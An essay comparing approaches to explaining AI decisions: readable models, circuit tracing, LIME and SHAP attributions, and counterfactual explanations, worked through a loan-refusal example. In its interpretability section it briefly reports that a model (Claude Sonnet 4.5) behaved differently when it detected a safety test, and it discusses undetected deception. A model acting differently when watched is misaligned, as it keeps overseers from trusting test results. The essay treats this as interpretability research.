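The argument is strongest for tables of meaningful inputs, such as income or number of arrests. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, acknowledge that neural networks lead in computer vision but maintain that one can "pretty much always" find an accurate and interpretable model. A single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be useless even if it were accurate. The same is true of raw sound and largely true of text. The many-good-models argument is also weaker when the outcome follows exactly from a complicated rule, because few simple models come close.

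For images, Rudin proposes building the reasoning into the network. One design for identifying birds compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adds up the similarities to identify the bird. These networks have been about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A birdwatcher can follow the comparisons, and they determine the network's answer. But the network still measures similarity with many layers that nobody can read, so "this throat looks like that throat" faithfully describes only the last stage.

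By 2024 Rudin and colleagues allowed exceptions to their default, including tasks where models are perfectly accurate and cases where there is no practical way to build a readable one. No readable model comes near the abilities of a large language model, so the last exception now covers much of AI, though not most credit scoring or bail decisions. For those, Rudin proposed banning a black box wherever an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least requiring its seller to report how accurate readable alternatives are. The weaker proposal seems hard to oppose, because it would test her premises case by case.

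### Readable by whom?

Rudin says that interpretability has no all-purpose definition and that its meaning depends on the field. She suggests keeping models small because people can hold only about seven things in mind at once. Neither point shows that a particular reader will do better with a readable model, and the best-known test of that idea had discouraging results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 members of the public, recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw its formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two inputs or eight. The two-input version was

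price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

Everyone saw the same apartments, all eight facts about each one, and the same predicted prices, so any differences between groups had to come from how the model was presented.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. Their advantage over the other groups was large, about 0.9 standard deviations (p < 0.001). Those who saw the eight-input formula were the worst, behind even those who saw no formula.

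Understanding the model did not help people use it. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the participants, so they would have done better by staying close to its predictions. Participants who saw the short formula stayed no closer to them than participants who had the eight-input model with its formula hidden (p = 0.5).

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it gave an absurd price of about $1.5 million. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who couldn't. The effect was modest, about 0.2 standard deviations (p = 0.003), and the published statistics imply a gap of roughly $37,000 between the groups. The effect appeared again when 750 new participants saw prices scaled down to ordinary American levels.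 For a less unusual apartment, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the groups did not differ significantly in how far they moved from the model's price.

The last two experiments suggest why. In one, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula disappeared. In the other, 800 people saw two odd apartments, and half of them were warned about the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without a warning, people shown the formula again did worse, but the difference was not significant among those who were warned. The researchers think the formula took up attention that people would otherwise have given to the apartment.

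Defenders of readable models can reasonably reply that the researchers chose the three-bathroom apartment because they had read the formula and could see that it overvalued bathrooms. Readability exposed the mistake to people who had time to examine the model, but not to people pricing one apartment after another. Engineers and regulators examine models as the researchers did, and one fix by either protects every later user. The experiments also didn't test post-hoc explanations, so they don't show that those would have worked better. And the participants were not professionals, whereas an experienced estate agent might have noticed the mistake with or without the formula.

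The results count against the common assumption that showing a loan officer the scoring rule will by itself help the officer catch bad scores. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest hiding the formula until a user asks for it, flagging unusual cases, and having people make their own estimate first. A lender can do all three with a readable model.

### Reading the circuits of a neural network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability make the same demand of models that have no short formula. They try to work out the calculation inside a neural network and describe it in terms people can follow. They often look for a circuit, the set of connected internal parts that produces a particular behaviour.

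Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic had released the year before. When they asked it to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, it correctly answered Austin. They wanted to know whether the model had worked out that the state was Texas or had simply memorised the answer. They proceeded like this:

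1. A single neuron in the model usually takes part in many unrelated tasks, so labelling neurons is little help. The team trained a replacement model that imitates them using 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognisable idea, such as Texas.
2. They ran the sentence through the replacement. Wherever it failed to match the original, they added a correction that nobody can interpret. They also copied over, without explaining it, the original's pattern of attention, which controls how information moves between words.
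3. They calculated how strongly each active feature influenced the others and the answer. This produced an attribution graph, a diagram of influences, from which they removed the weak links.
4. They read passages of text that activated each feature, gave the features labels, and grouped related ones by hand.
5. They went back to the original model and interfered with it to see whether the diagram was right.

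In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The model also used a more direct shortcut. When the team suppressed the Texas features and switched on those for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is good evidence that the intermediate step is real, and far better evidence than the model's own explanation, since the model might give the textbook reasoning regardless of what it had done.

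### How much the circuits cover

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then its explanations captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. No one has a reliable figure for the share of a model's computation that such explanations cover.

Later work has not closed the gap. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reports that most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token (a word or part of one). Behaviour that unfolds over a long answer is much harder to trace. Training the replacement parts for a model with 9 billion parameters can already take thousands of hours of processor time, and the survey calls this intractable for the largest models. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) finds that most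 detailed analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests.

Even a careful explanation of how a network works can turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues describe small networks that learned an operation on mathematical groups. One team explained the algorithm the networks had learned, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and offered another, and a third showed that both teams had missed something.

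By Rudin's standard, most of this work is still post-hoc explanation, because the readable replacement is a second model that approximates the first. Some researchers in the field apply the same standard to their own work. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) states that a full explanation should be an algorithm essentially equivalent to the network's own, and that the paper's attribution graphs fall short because nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone.

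Training a network to be readable from the start is closer to Rudin's programme. Barez and colleagues describe a method by Gao and colleagues that sets most of a language model's connections to zero during training, in some cases leaving fewer than 1%. The remaining circuits are much smaller, and tests confirm that they are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour being studied. But the models perform worse. Making them bigger recovers some of the lost performance, but training takes far more compute than usual, and nobody has kept such models readable beyond tens of millions of active connections. So for language there is a trade-off between readability and ability, which Rudin did not find in credit data.

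### Who can use a circuit

At present only specialists can read the graphs that circuit tracing produces. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface for exploring the graphs takes time to master, and that the labels on features are rough and leave out a lot. A reader has to know what a feature is, which parts of the graph are unexplained corrections, and which links the team confirmed in the original model. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* describes software Anthropic released in 2025 that lets anyone produce these graphs for some publicly available models, but users still need to know how to interpret them.

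*ADAG* (2026) addresses the same difficulty, that circuits still take much work to read after researchers have found and verified them. The system groups features that play similar roles and uses a language model to describe each group and check the description. This could help many more people understand circuits. It also adds another layer that might be wrong, because the reader gets a plain-language description of a diagram of an approximation of the model.

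Researchers disagree about whether a complete account of a model's computation is worth pursuing. Barez and colleagues call the two camps ambitious and pragmatic. The ambitious camp argues that partial understanding can't rule out a hidden fault. If researchers have examined 30% of a model's computation and found no sign of deception, deception could still be in the other 70%. This camp accepts that current tools are far from adequate and proposes to measure progress against tests that become stricter over time.

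The pragmatic camp wants researchers to work on whatever will most help make future models safe, whether or not that involves looking inside them. One of its examples is Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved differently when it detected signs of a safety test. Researchers found an internal signal linked to this awareness, suppressed it, and observed how the model then behaved, without needing a full account of how the awareness arose. Pragmatists can also point out that automated systems for investigating models have so far gained no clear benefit from tools that read a model's internals, compared with testing its behaviour alone.

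The ambitious camp seems right that only a nearly complete account of a model could show that it lacks a dangerous tendency. But ordinary users usually have much narrower questions, so this is a poor reason to give them circuits. A refused applicant would be better off with a one-sentence explanation than with an attribution graph. An engineer could still use the graph to test that explanation, by suppressing the part of the model that supposedly represents the applicant's late payments and seeing whether the refusal changes.

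## The case for feature attributions

Nobody can interpret the most accurate models for images and text, and even in lending, a company may already have a complex model that works well. Defenders of feature attributions would keep such a model and explain each output by stating how much each input contributed.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that larger datasets have increased the benefits of complex models, and propose explaining such a model with a second, simpler one. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, argue that a method that needs only a model's inputs and outputs works on any model, including types that don't exist yet, and lets an engineer compare very different candidates in the same terms. Attributions are now among the most common post-hoc explanations, according to *Does Explanation Correctness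 Matter?* (2026). For images, they are usually heat maps, which some diagnosis experiments have tested.

Rudin objects that a summary of a complex model must be wrong somewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues concede this for the model as a whole, and aim only for an explanation that matches the model's behaviour near the input a person asked about.

### Fitting a simple model nearby

Their method is LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. For a model that sorts texts by topic, it works like this:

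1. List the words in the text and treat each one as present or absent, whatever more complicated form the model uses internally.
2. Make several thousand variants of the text by deleting words at random.
3. Run the model on every variant and record its output.
4. Give each variant a weight of exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original text and σ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. Variants close to the original count most.
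5. Choose a small number of words, K, and fit a weighted sum of them to the recorded outputs.

The weights in the final sum are the explanation. A positive weight means the word counted towards the topic, and a negative weight means it counted against it. With 5,000 variants, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a forest of 1,000 decision trees.

The best example of LIME's usefulness is a classifier that Ribeiro and colleagues trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. It correctly classified 94% of messages it had not seen before, so an engineer might well have deployed it. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier had learned a pattern that would not hold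 outside this collection, and this could not be seen from the accuracy figure. In other tests, people without machine-learning expertise used LIME to pick the better of two classifiers and to improve a bad one.

Ribeiro and colleagues expected lay people to be comfortable with a few weighted inputs, and thought machine-learning practitioners might manage a small diagram of probabilities. They suggested setting K to the number of words the reader could handle, but left this for later work. Like the detail limit in Wallis and Shortliffe's medical program, K changes the amount of explanation but not the kind.

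"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, describes two of the method's limits. If a model labels sepia photographs "retro", no list of image patches can explain the label, because the sepia tone covers the whole image. If the model is highly non-linear even close to the original input, a weighted sum will fit it badly. LIME can measure how poor the fit is, and a designer can show the user that measurement.

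### Dividing the score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee's method, SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else is playing. In SHAP the inputs are the players, and they share the difference between the model's output for this person and its output for some reference. The share of input i is

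φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in S have this person's values. If the inputs are switched one at a time from the reference to the person's values, the formula gives the change in output when input i switches, averaged over every possible order.

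The lender's rule is simple enough to understand without a summary like this, so the arithmetic is easy to check. A reference applicant with an income of $50,000, debt of $10,000 and no late payments scores 3.5, and the refused applicant scores −1. Her income is $10,000 less, which lowers her score by 0.5. Her extra $10,000 of debt lowers it by 1, and her two late payments lower it by 3. The attributions are therefore −0.5, −1 and −3, which add up to the gap of −4.5. Switching the features in a different order would give the same attributions, because the rule is a sum.

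Order starts to matter once inputs interact. Suppose the lender deducts another point from anyone who has both debt of $20,000 or more and at least two late payments. The applicant now scores −2. Whichever of the two inputs switches second sets off the penalty and takes the blame for all of it:

| Order of switching | Change from debt | Change from late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Debt first | −1 | −4 |
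| Late payments first | −2 | −3 |
| Average | −1.5 | −3.5 |

Income still accounts for −0.5 wherever it comes in the order. The penalty is split equally, with half a point added to each of the two inputs responsible for it.

Lundberg and Lee defend this way of sharing with a proof. They require attributions to add up to the model's output and to assign zero to a missing input. They also require that if a model changes so that an input counts for more, whatever the other inputs are, its attribution does not fall. Among explanations that assign one number to each input, only Shapley values meet all three conditions. LIME's usual settings violate at least one, but LIME with a different formula for weighting the variants produces Shapley values. This version, KernelSHAP, also saves computation, since a model with 20 inputs has more than a million possible sets S.

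The equal split is fair, but it could mislead the applicant. Cutting her debt to $10,000 would remove the whole penalty, raise her score from −2 to 0 and get her the loan. But a debt attribution of −1.5 seems to mean that the cut would raise her score only to −0.5, which is still a refusal. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one number per input can fail even for very simple functions in which a group of inputs works together, and proposes attributions to groups instead. With group attributions, the applicant would see a separate entry of −1 for debt and late payments combined.

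### Choosing the reference

The attributions also depend on whom the lender compares her with. This table keeps the penalty and changes only the reference applicant:

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 income, $10,000 debt, no late payments | 3.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| $30,000 income, $20,000 debt, no late payments | 1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | −4 |
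| Blank application, with zero for everything | 2 | +2 | −2.5 | −3.5 |

When the reference applicant is the $30,000 earner, her income counts in her favour and her debt contributes nothing. The explanation attributes the whole penalty to her late payments, because the reference applicant already has enough debt to trigger it. All three rows correctly explain the same refusal by the same model. A lender could therefore play down the role of income by choosing a suitable reference applicant, while reporting only correct numbers.

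SHAP usually compares a person with many past cases, but someone still has to decide how to represent an absent input. One option is to fill the gap with values from randomly chosen past applicants. This can produce very unlikely combinations, such as a huge income with a student's debts. Another option is to draw only on past applicants who resemble this one in the remaining inputs. The combinations are then realistic, but an input that the model doesn't use can receive a large attribution. If borrowers who change jobs often also tend to pay late, this version could attribute an applicant's refusal to her job changes, even though the lender's rule doesn't use them.

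Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two options agree only when the inputs are statistically independent. They conclude that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method" and propose a checklist of assumptions for researchers to report alongside any attribution. The checklist would help an engineer a good deal, but it would probably do little for an applicant, who cannot judge whether the lender chose a sensible reference.

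### When methods disagree

An engineer who doubts one attribution method can try another, but the second may rank the inputs differently. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who worked with such tools. Twenty-two almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 (84%) had often seen them disagree. One had seen two methods disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards or against a loan denial.

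The team then compared six methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, on four datasets. How much the methods disagreed varied widely. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. For photographs divided into large patches, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked the patches almost identically, with a correlation of 0.90. Two other methods, which rank single pixels, showed almost no agreement, with a correlation of 0.001.

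Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 practitioners and researchers pairs of explanations for one network's predictions about criminal defendants, and asked which they would rely on if the two disagreed. Participants chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements where it was an option, and a simpler method, gradient times input, in only 7%. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's theory or publication date, and another 32% were that the explanation matched their intuition. In 23% of cases, they said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements in their own work, 12 (86%) used a personal rule of thumb or did not know how to settle them, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

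Choosing the explanation that matches one's intuition is the most worrying of these habits. Engineers use attributions partly to find out whether the model does something unexpected, and this habit discards the evidence that it does.

Defenders can reply that much of the disagreement comes from methods measuring different things. On the tabular data, two methods that measure how steeply the output changes near the input agreed strongly, and so did two that multiply this steepness by the input's value or its distance from a baseline. The disagreements were between the two pairs. In the lender's original rule, another $10,000 of debt always lowers the score by 1, yet debt contributes nothing when the applicant is compared with a reference applicant who owes the same amount. Both figures are correct, so it makes little sense to ask which method is right until the engineer has said what the attribution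 is for.

Agreement between methods does not prove accuracy either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP and two other methods to features inside a neural network, like those that Lindsey and colleagues labelled. In one part of the study, the three methods' results correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80, but they poorly matched the effects of interfering with the features.

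### What an attribution cannot reveal

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some questions cannot be answered from an attribution. The theorem covers methods whose attributions add up to the difference between the output and the reference, and which treat inputs separately when the model does. These methods include SHAP and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's steepness along a path from a baseline to the actual input.

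A version of the loan case shows the idea. Here are the points that two models award for income, with everything else the same:

| Income | Lender's rule | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 2 | 2 |
| $45,000 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| $50,000 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The applicant's income of $40,000 gets an attribution of −0.5 under both models, relative to a reference income of $50,000. But if she earns $5,000 more, her score rises under the lender's rule and falls under the other model. The attribution reflects only the scores at $40,000 and $50,000, while she is asking what happens just above her current income.

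By the theorem, such pairs always exist when a model can be flexible enough, as ordinary neural networks are. A user with only the attribution cannot be sure of doing better than random guessing at whether raising an input would raise the output, or whether the output depends on that input near its current value. Researchers do draw such conclusions from attributions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite an analysis of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival.

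The proof covers the worst case, so real models may be easier to explain, and most methods give the right answer for models that are plain sums. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three sets of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and two simple measures of steepness sometimes did much better on the tables, where the networks had probably learned fairly simple patterns, but no method did well on images. I trust these experiments more than the theorem as a guide to practice, although they test only questions about small changes to one input.

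Defenders of SHAP can fairly say that it is meant to divide the difference between a prediction and a baseline among the inputs, not to predict the effect of changing an input. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that SHAP scores can mislead even for simple models, and calls for researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions in the many papers that used the SHAP software. That seems right for papers that used the scores to decide which inputs could be ignored, but too broad for papers that only describe how the difference is divided.

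Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding on the exact question and testing the model on it directly. To learn whether a higher income would help the applicant, the lender can change the income and run the model again. Broader questions take more runs. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that checking whether a model is sensitive to a ten-pixel watermark would take roughly 20,000 runs to catch over 90% of cases, assuming the model's output cannot change too abruptly. This takes a lot of computation, but it comes with a guarantee that an attribution lacks.

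*Feature salience* (2026) argues that attributions depend on how much an input stands out, not on how informative it is for the task. Users also often assume, mistakenly, that a strongly highlighted input helps to tell one class from another, as a watermark would if it appeared mainly on pictures of horses. An engineer who sees a highlighted watermark should therefore check whether it differs between the classes before concluding that the model has taken a shortcut.

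### Data scientists who misread the charts

These limits would matter less if the people who use attributions understood them. Data scientists are the best placed to understand them, and in *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues tested how well they do.

The team first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted from 1994 census data whether people earned more than $50,000. The researchers had planted several faults in the data, such as changing the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as careless handling of missing values might do. Five participants used SHAP charts, and the other six used charts from a readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each input. On average, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems the study covered, yet they rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Only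 four noticed anything odd about age 38. One saw the spike at that age and accepted it, saying, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it".

In a later survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts in which the researchers had scrambled the labels so that the least important inputs appeared as the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than the others did, but they found the explanations about as reasonable and were no less willing to deploy the model. One who saw a scrambled SHAP chart wrote that it made sense for education, full-time private work and marriage to point to a high income. In MIT Technology Review's *Why asking an AI to explain itself can make things worse* (2020), Kaur called this habit of inventing stories to justify oddities particularly surprising.

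Most participants also could not say what the charts measured, although each had a tutorial. For explanations of a single prediction, 5.6% accurately described the score axis, and 54.6% did not understand it at all. Many thought this axis showed the model's prediction.

People with more machine-learning expertise read the charts more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model to use. But experience correlated only weakly with doubts about the explanations (−0.17), and one participant with four years' experience saw nothing wrong with a scrambled chart. Users of the readable model read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and found the work less demanding, which supports Rudin's argument. The survey participants couldn't explore the data themselves, as they would at work, so they may have missed things they would normally catch.

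Knowledge of the subject doesn't solve the problem either. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions of Shapley values that differ in what they count as an absent input. Thirty-seven people, including professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews with identical-looking charts. No version made their decisions more accurate than having no explanation, but explanations made them more confident. Standard numerical tests of explanation quality did not predict which version people would find clear.

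### Conclusions that go beyond the chart

Refused applicants have less training than any of these groups, and they are likely to ask what they should change. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people with no formal machine learning training about a model that scored requests for a higher credit card limit. All nine could read from a SHAP chart which inputs had mattered most and whether each had helped or hurt. Four then inferred from the chart how the score would change if an input increased, which the chart doesn't show. One reasoned that because three inputs had hurt the score, their values must be too low and the customer should raise them.

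Few customers would make that mistake about debt, because most know that more debt counts against them. But credit models use many inputs whose direction a customer can't guess, and the model with the dip at $45,000 shows that even income can have an unexpected effect. The customers who most need guidance are also the least able to notice when they have misread the chart.

Xuan and colleagues then tested 316 people online, about half of them with SHAP charts. Some of the test questions could not be answered from the chart, and the correct response to these was "cannot tell from this explanation". Participants given only the chart and a short note on what it showed answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly but recognised only 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. Those who had first practised with a chatbot that pointed out when their questions went beyond the chart recognised 49.7%,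 and those whose chatbot also supplied a different explanation that answered the question recognised 65.7%. The chatbot was not available during the test, so these participants had learned something about the chart itself. They also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply become more cautious.

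## The case for contrastive and counterfactual explanations

A refused applicant who asks what she should change can't get the answer from a SHAP chart. Some researchers would choose the form of explanation to fit questions like hers. They argue that AI systems should explain things the way people explain them to one another, which psychologists and philosophers have studied.

### How people explain things to one another

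For *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the computer scientist Tim Miller surveyed more than 250 publications from the social sciences and philosophy. He reports that people who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Their question is contrastive even when they don't state the alternative. In an example from *Explainable AI* by Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), someone asks why Mr Jones opened the window. "Because he was hot" is a poor answer if they are wondering why he didn't turn on the air conditioning, since the heat would explain either action.

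People also usually give only one or two causes, favouring those that are unusual or under someone's control, and rely on the listener to fill in the rest. A barn fire requires oxygen, dry hay and a lack of sprinklers, but people blame a dropped cigarette, because most barns have the other three conditions and don't burn.

Finally, explanations are social. People explaining something consider what the listener already believes and follow ordinary rules of conversation, such as saying only what is relevant. Miller adds that citing a cause works better than citing a probability. For example, an applicant told that a third of people with her record default would probably still ask why.

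Research on how people explain things needs some care when applied to machines. Miller and colleagues cite evidence that people favor simple explanations over more probable ones too strongly. They suggest that simple explanations may be more useful if the main goal is trust, but trust does harm when the output is wrong. Miller's findings seem more useful for understanding what people are asking and how much they can take in than for deciding what a system should persuade them of. Miller has since proposed giving decision-makers evidence for and against several options, which is part of the case for showing evidence.

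### Inmates running the asylum

Miller, Howe and Sonenberg accuse AI researchers of building explanations for themselves. They borrow the phrase "inmates running the asylum" from Alan Cooper, who used it to describe programmers designing software to suit programmers. They argue that the people who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what would help someone who doesn't understand it.

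To test this, they reviewed a reading list that researchers in the field had compiled for a 2017 workshop on explainable AI. They judged 17 of the papers to be about explanation. Eleven of these cited no research on how people explain things, and only one based its algorithm on such research. Of the 14 that had a method to evaluate, four used data from experiments on human behaviour.

Miller and colleagues call this a light survey, and it was too small to describe a whole field. They gave the paper that introduced LIME a score of zero for use of social science, although they praise it for learning from its own experiments with users. But Moshkovitz and colleagues also found few user studies in their later count, which suggests that the criticism did not depend only on which papers Miller and colleagues chose.

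### How contrastive and counterfactual explanations differ

The same sentence is often both a contrastive and a counterfactual explanation. But a contrastive explanation must cite a difference from the alternative the person has in mind, while a counterfactual one can cite any change that would have altered the output.

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations differ when the alternative is a real case. Suppose a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns $40,000, owes $20,000 and has two late payments. She asks why it approved her colleague, who has the same income and debt but no late payments. The contrastive answer is her two late payments. It can't mention debt, because they owe the same amount. But she would have got the loan with $10,000 less debt, so debt belongs in a counterfactual answer. The contrastive answer also makes her seem further from approval than she was, since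 one fewer late payment would have been enough.

Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, separates questions about a real comparison, like this one, from questions about an outcome that never happened, such as why a program labelled a picture a crow instead of a magpie. Highlighting the beak, feathers and wings doesn't help, because magpies have them too. A good answer is that the bird lacks a magpie's white plumage.

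A counterfactual for the same picture could be useless. Pixel changes too small for a person to notice can switch an image classifier's label. Such a change is a correct counterfactual, but it doesn't show how crows differ from magpies. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) accept that counterfactuals are not yet reliable for images, because the altered picture may not resemble any real one.

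One difficulty with contrastive explanations is that the system has to know which alternative the user has in mind. When it identifies a bird as a crow, it can reasonably guess that the user is comparing it with a magpie. But a loan applicant could be comparing her refusal with her colleague's approval, her own approval two years ago, or the smaller loan she would have accepted. Some designers build the contrast around the mistake a user is likely to make, which requires a model of that user.

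### The nearest input that changes the output

Wachter and colleagues avoid the problem by fixing the alternative in advance as the outcome the person wanted. They then search for the smallest change to the input that would produce it. If x is the person's actual record, x′ an altered record, f the model and y′ the desired output, the search looks for the x′ with the lowest value of

λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

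The first term measures how far the model's output for the altered record is from the desired output, and the second measures how far the altered record is from the real one. The program repeats the search with larger values of λ until the output is close enough to the target. This method doesn't require a simplified copy of the model. Starting the search from several random records can produce several different counterfactuals.

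The distance d adds up the changes to all the inputs, after dividing each by how much that input normally varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a person's value for input k and the middle value. Dividing by it puts dollars and numbers of late payments on the same scale, so the program can compare them. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones favours answers that are easier to read because they change only one or two inputs.

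The counterfactual depends heavily on how distance is measured. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They then looked for the smallest change to each student's data that would produce an average prediction. For one student, using unscaled squared differences led to a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. The distance above instead raised the exam score from 18.3 to 34.9 and left the grade average unchanged.

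### Choosing among several answers

At least three single changes would reverse the refusal in the loan case. Which one is nearest depends on how much each factor varies among the other people in the lender's data. The table uses two invented groups of applicants. In group A, income typically varies by $10,000 and debt by $20,000. In group B, income typically varies by $40,000 and debt by $10,000. The number of late payments typically varies by one in both groups.

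| Change to her record | New score | Distance in group A | Distance in group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fewer late payment | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| $10,000 less debt | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $20,000 more income | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |

In group A the lender would tell her to reduce her debt, and in group B to earn more, though neither she nor the rule has changed. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) object to this in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*. How much incomes vary among other applicants doesn't measure how hard it would be for her to earn more. If more than half of applicants have no late payments, the formula can also break down, because the typical variation is zero and the program can't divide by it.

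Any one of the three answers, given alone, could also mislead her, because each change in the table is enough to reverse the refusal but none is necessary. An applicant who hears only about income could give up without knowing that paying off $10,000 would have worked. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons from sufficient ones and shows that nearly all existing methods produce one family of sufficient reasons.

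The nearest change may not involve the main reason for the refusal either. American credit law instead requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for a refusal, in practice no more than four. One officially suggested method is to pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below the average applicant. If the average applicant matches the $50,000 earner in the SHAP example, the refused applicant's late payments count most against her. The American notice would name them, while a counterfactual from group A would mention only debt. Barocas and colleagues describe the notice as closer to a justification and the counterfactual as closer to practical advice. But the notice can be very vague, since a lender may write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's was too short.

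Wachter and colleagues reply that a lender should often give several counterfactuals, chosen to suit the applicant's circumstances. This addresses the worry that a single counterfactual could mislead, but the lender still chooses which ones to give. A lender that sells debt-consolidation loans, for instance, would have a reason to mention debt first. To choose well for the applicant, the lender would also have to learn more about her life, which would mean her giving up some privacy.

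She could choose for herself if the lender let her try out changes on a website, but Barocas and colleagues warn that enough answers would reveal the model. Two of the answers above already show that a dollar of debt counts twice as much as a dollar of income, because either $10,000 less debt or $20,000 more income brings her exactly to the line. Companies that want to protect a formula may therefore refuse to give many counterfactuals. The person's interest seems stronger than the company's for decisions about mortgages, and weaker for decisions about adverts.

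### Changes that a person cannot make

She can't follow "one fewer late payment" as advice, because she can't go back and pay a bill on time. At best she can wait for the entry to drop off her file. Other inputs, such as age, will never change in the direction she needs.

One remedy is to let the search change only the inputs a person can influence. Wachter and colleagues agree that companies should consider how easily an input can change when choosing which counterfactuals to give. The time a change takes also matters. Barocas and colleagues imagine an applicant who could qualify for credit either by earning $5,000 more or by staying in his job for another six months. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he would do better to wait. But if he needs credit now and can move to a better-paid job at once, it is more useful to mention income.

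Leaving out of counterfactuals everything a person can't change would sometimes hide what they most need to know. In the law school example, the counterfactuals for both black students included changing their race to white. A student could use this evidence that the prediction depended on race in a challenge, like the age limit in Górski's example. A lender could keep such counterfactuals and label them as grounds for complaint rather than as advice.

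A decision may depend on race even if a counterfactual explanation of it doesn't mention race, because each counterfactual describes only some of the inputs that affect the output. Wachter and colleagues think large statistical studies are better than explanations of single decisions for finding systematic discrimination.

### When changing one input changes another

The three counterfactuals assume that everything else stays the same, but other things may change too. Suppose the applicant borrows $10,000 for a training course and then earns $20,000 more. Her new debt cancels the point she gains from the extra income, so her score stays at −1 and the lender refuses her again. If she instead works longer hours, earns $10,000 more and uses some of it to pay off $5,000 of debt, her score reaches 0 and she gets the loan with half the rise in income specified in the counterfactual.

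Barocas and colleagues make the same point about income and length of employment. An applicant who changes jobs for a higher salary resets their length of employment to zero, and may still be rejected. If they wait for a raise instead, their income and length of employment both increase, so they need less extra income than the explanation suggested.

Wachter and colleagues reply that a counterfactual can change several inputs together, such as income and career. They add that an accurate causal model is hard to build and harder to explain to the public, and they think it would mainly help experts, such as doctors choosing a treatment. Their best reply is that counterfactuals also help people check their data for mistakes. A clerk who mistypes an income doesn't change the debt, so treating the inputs as independent makes sense for this purpose.

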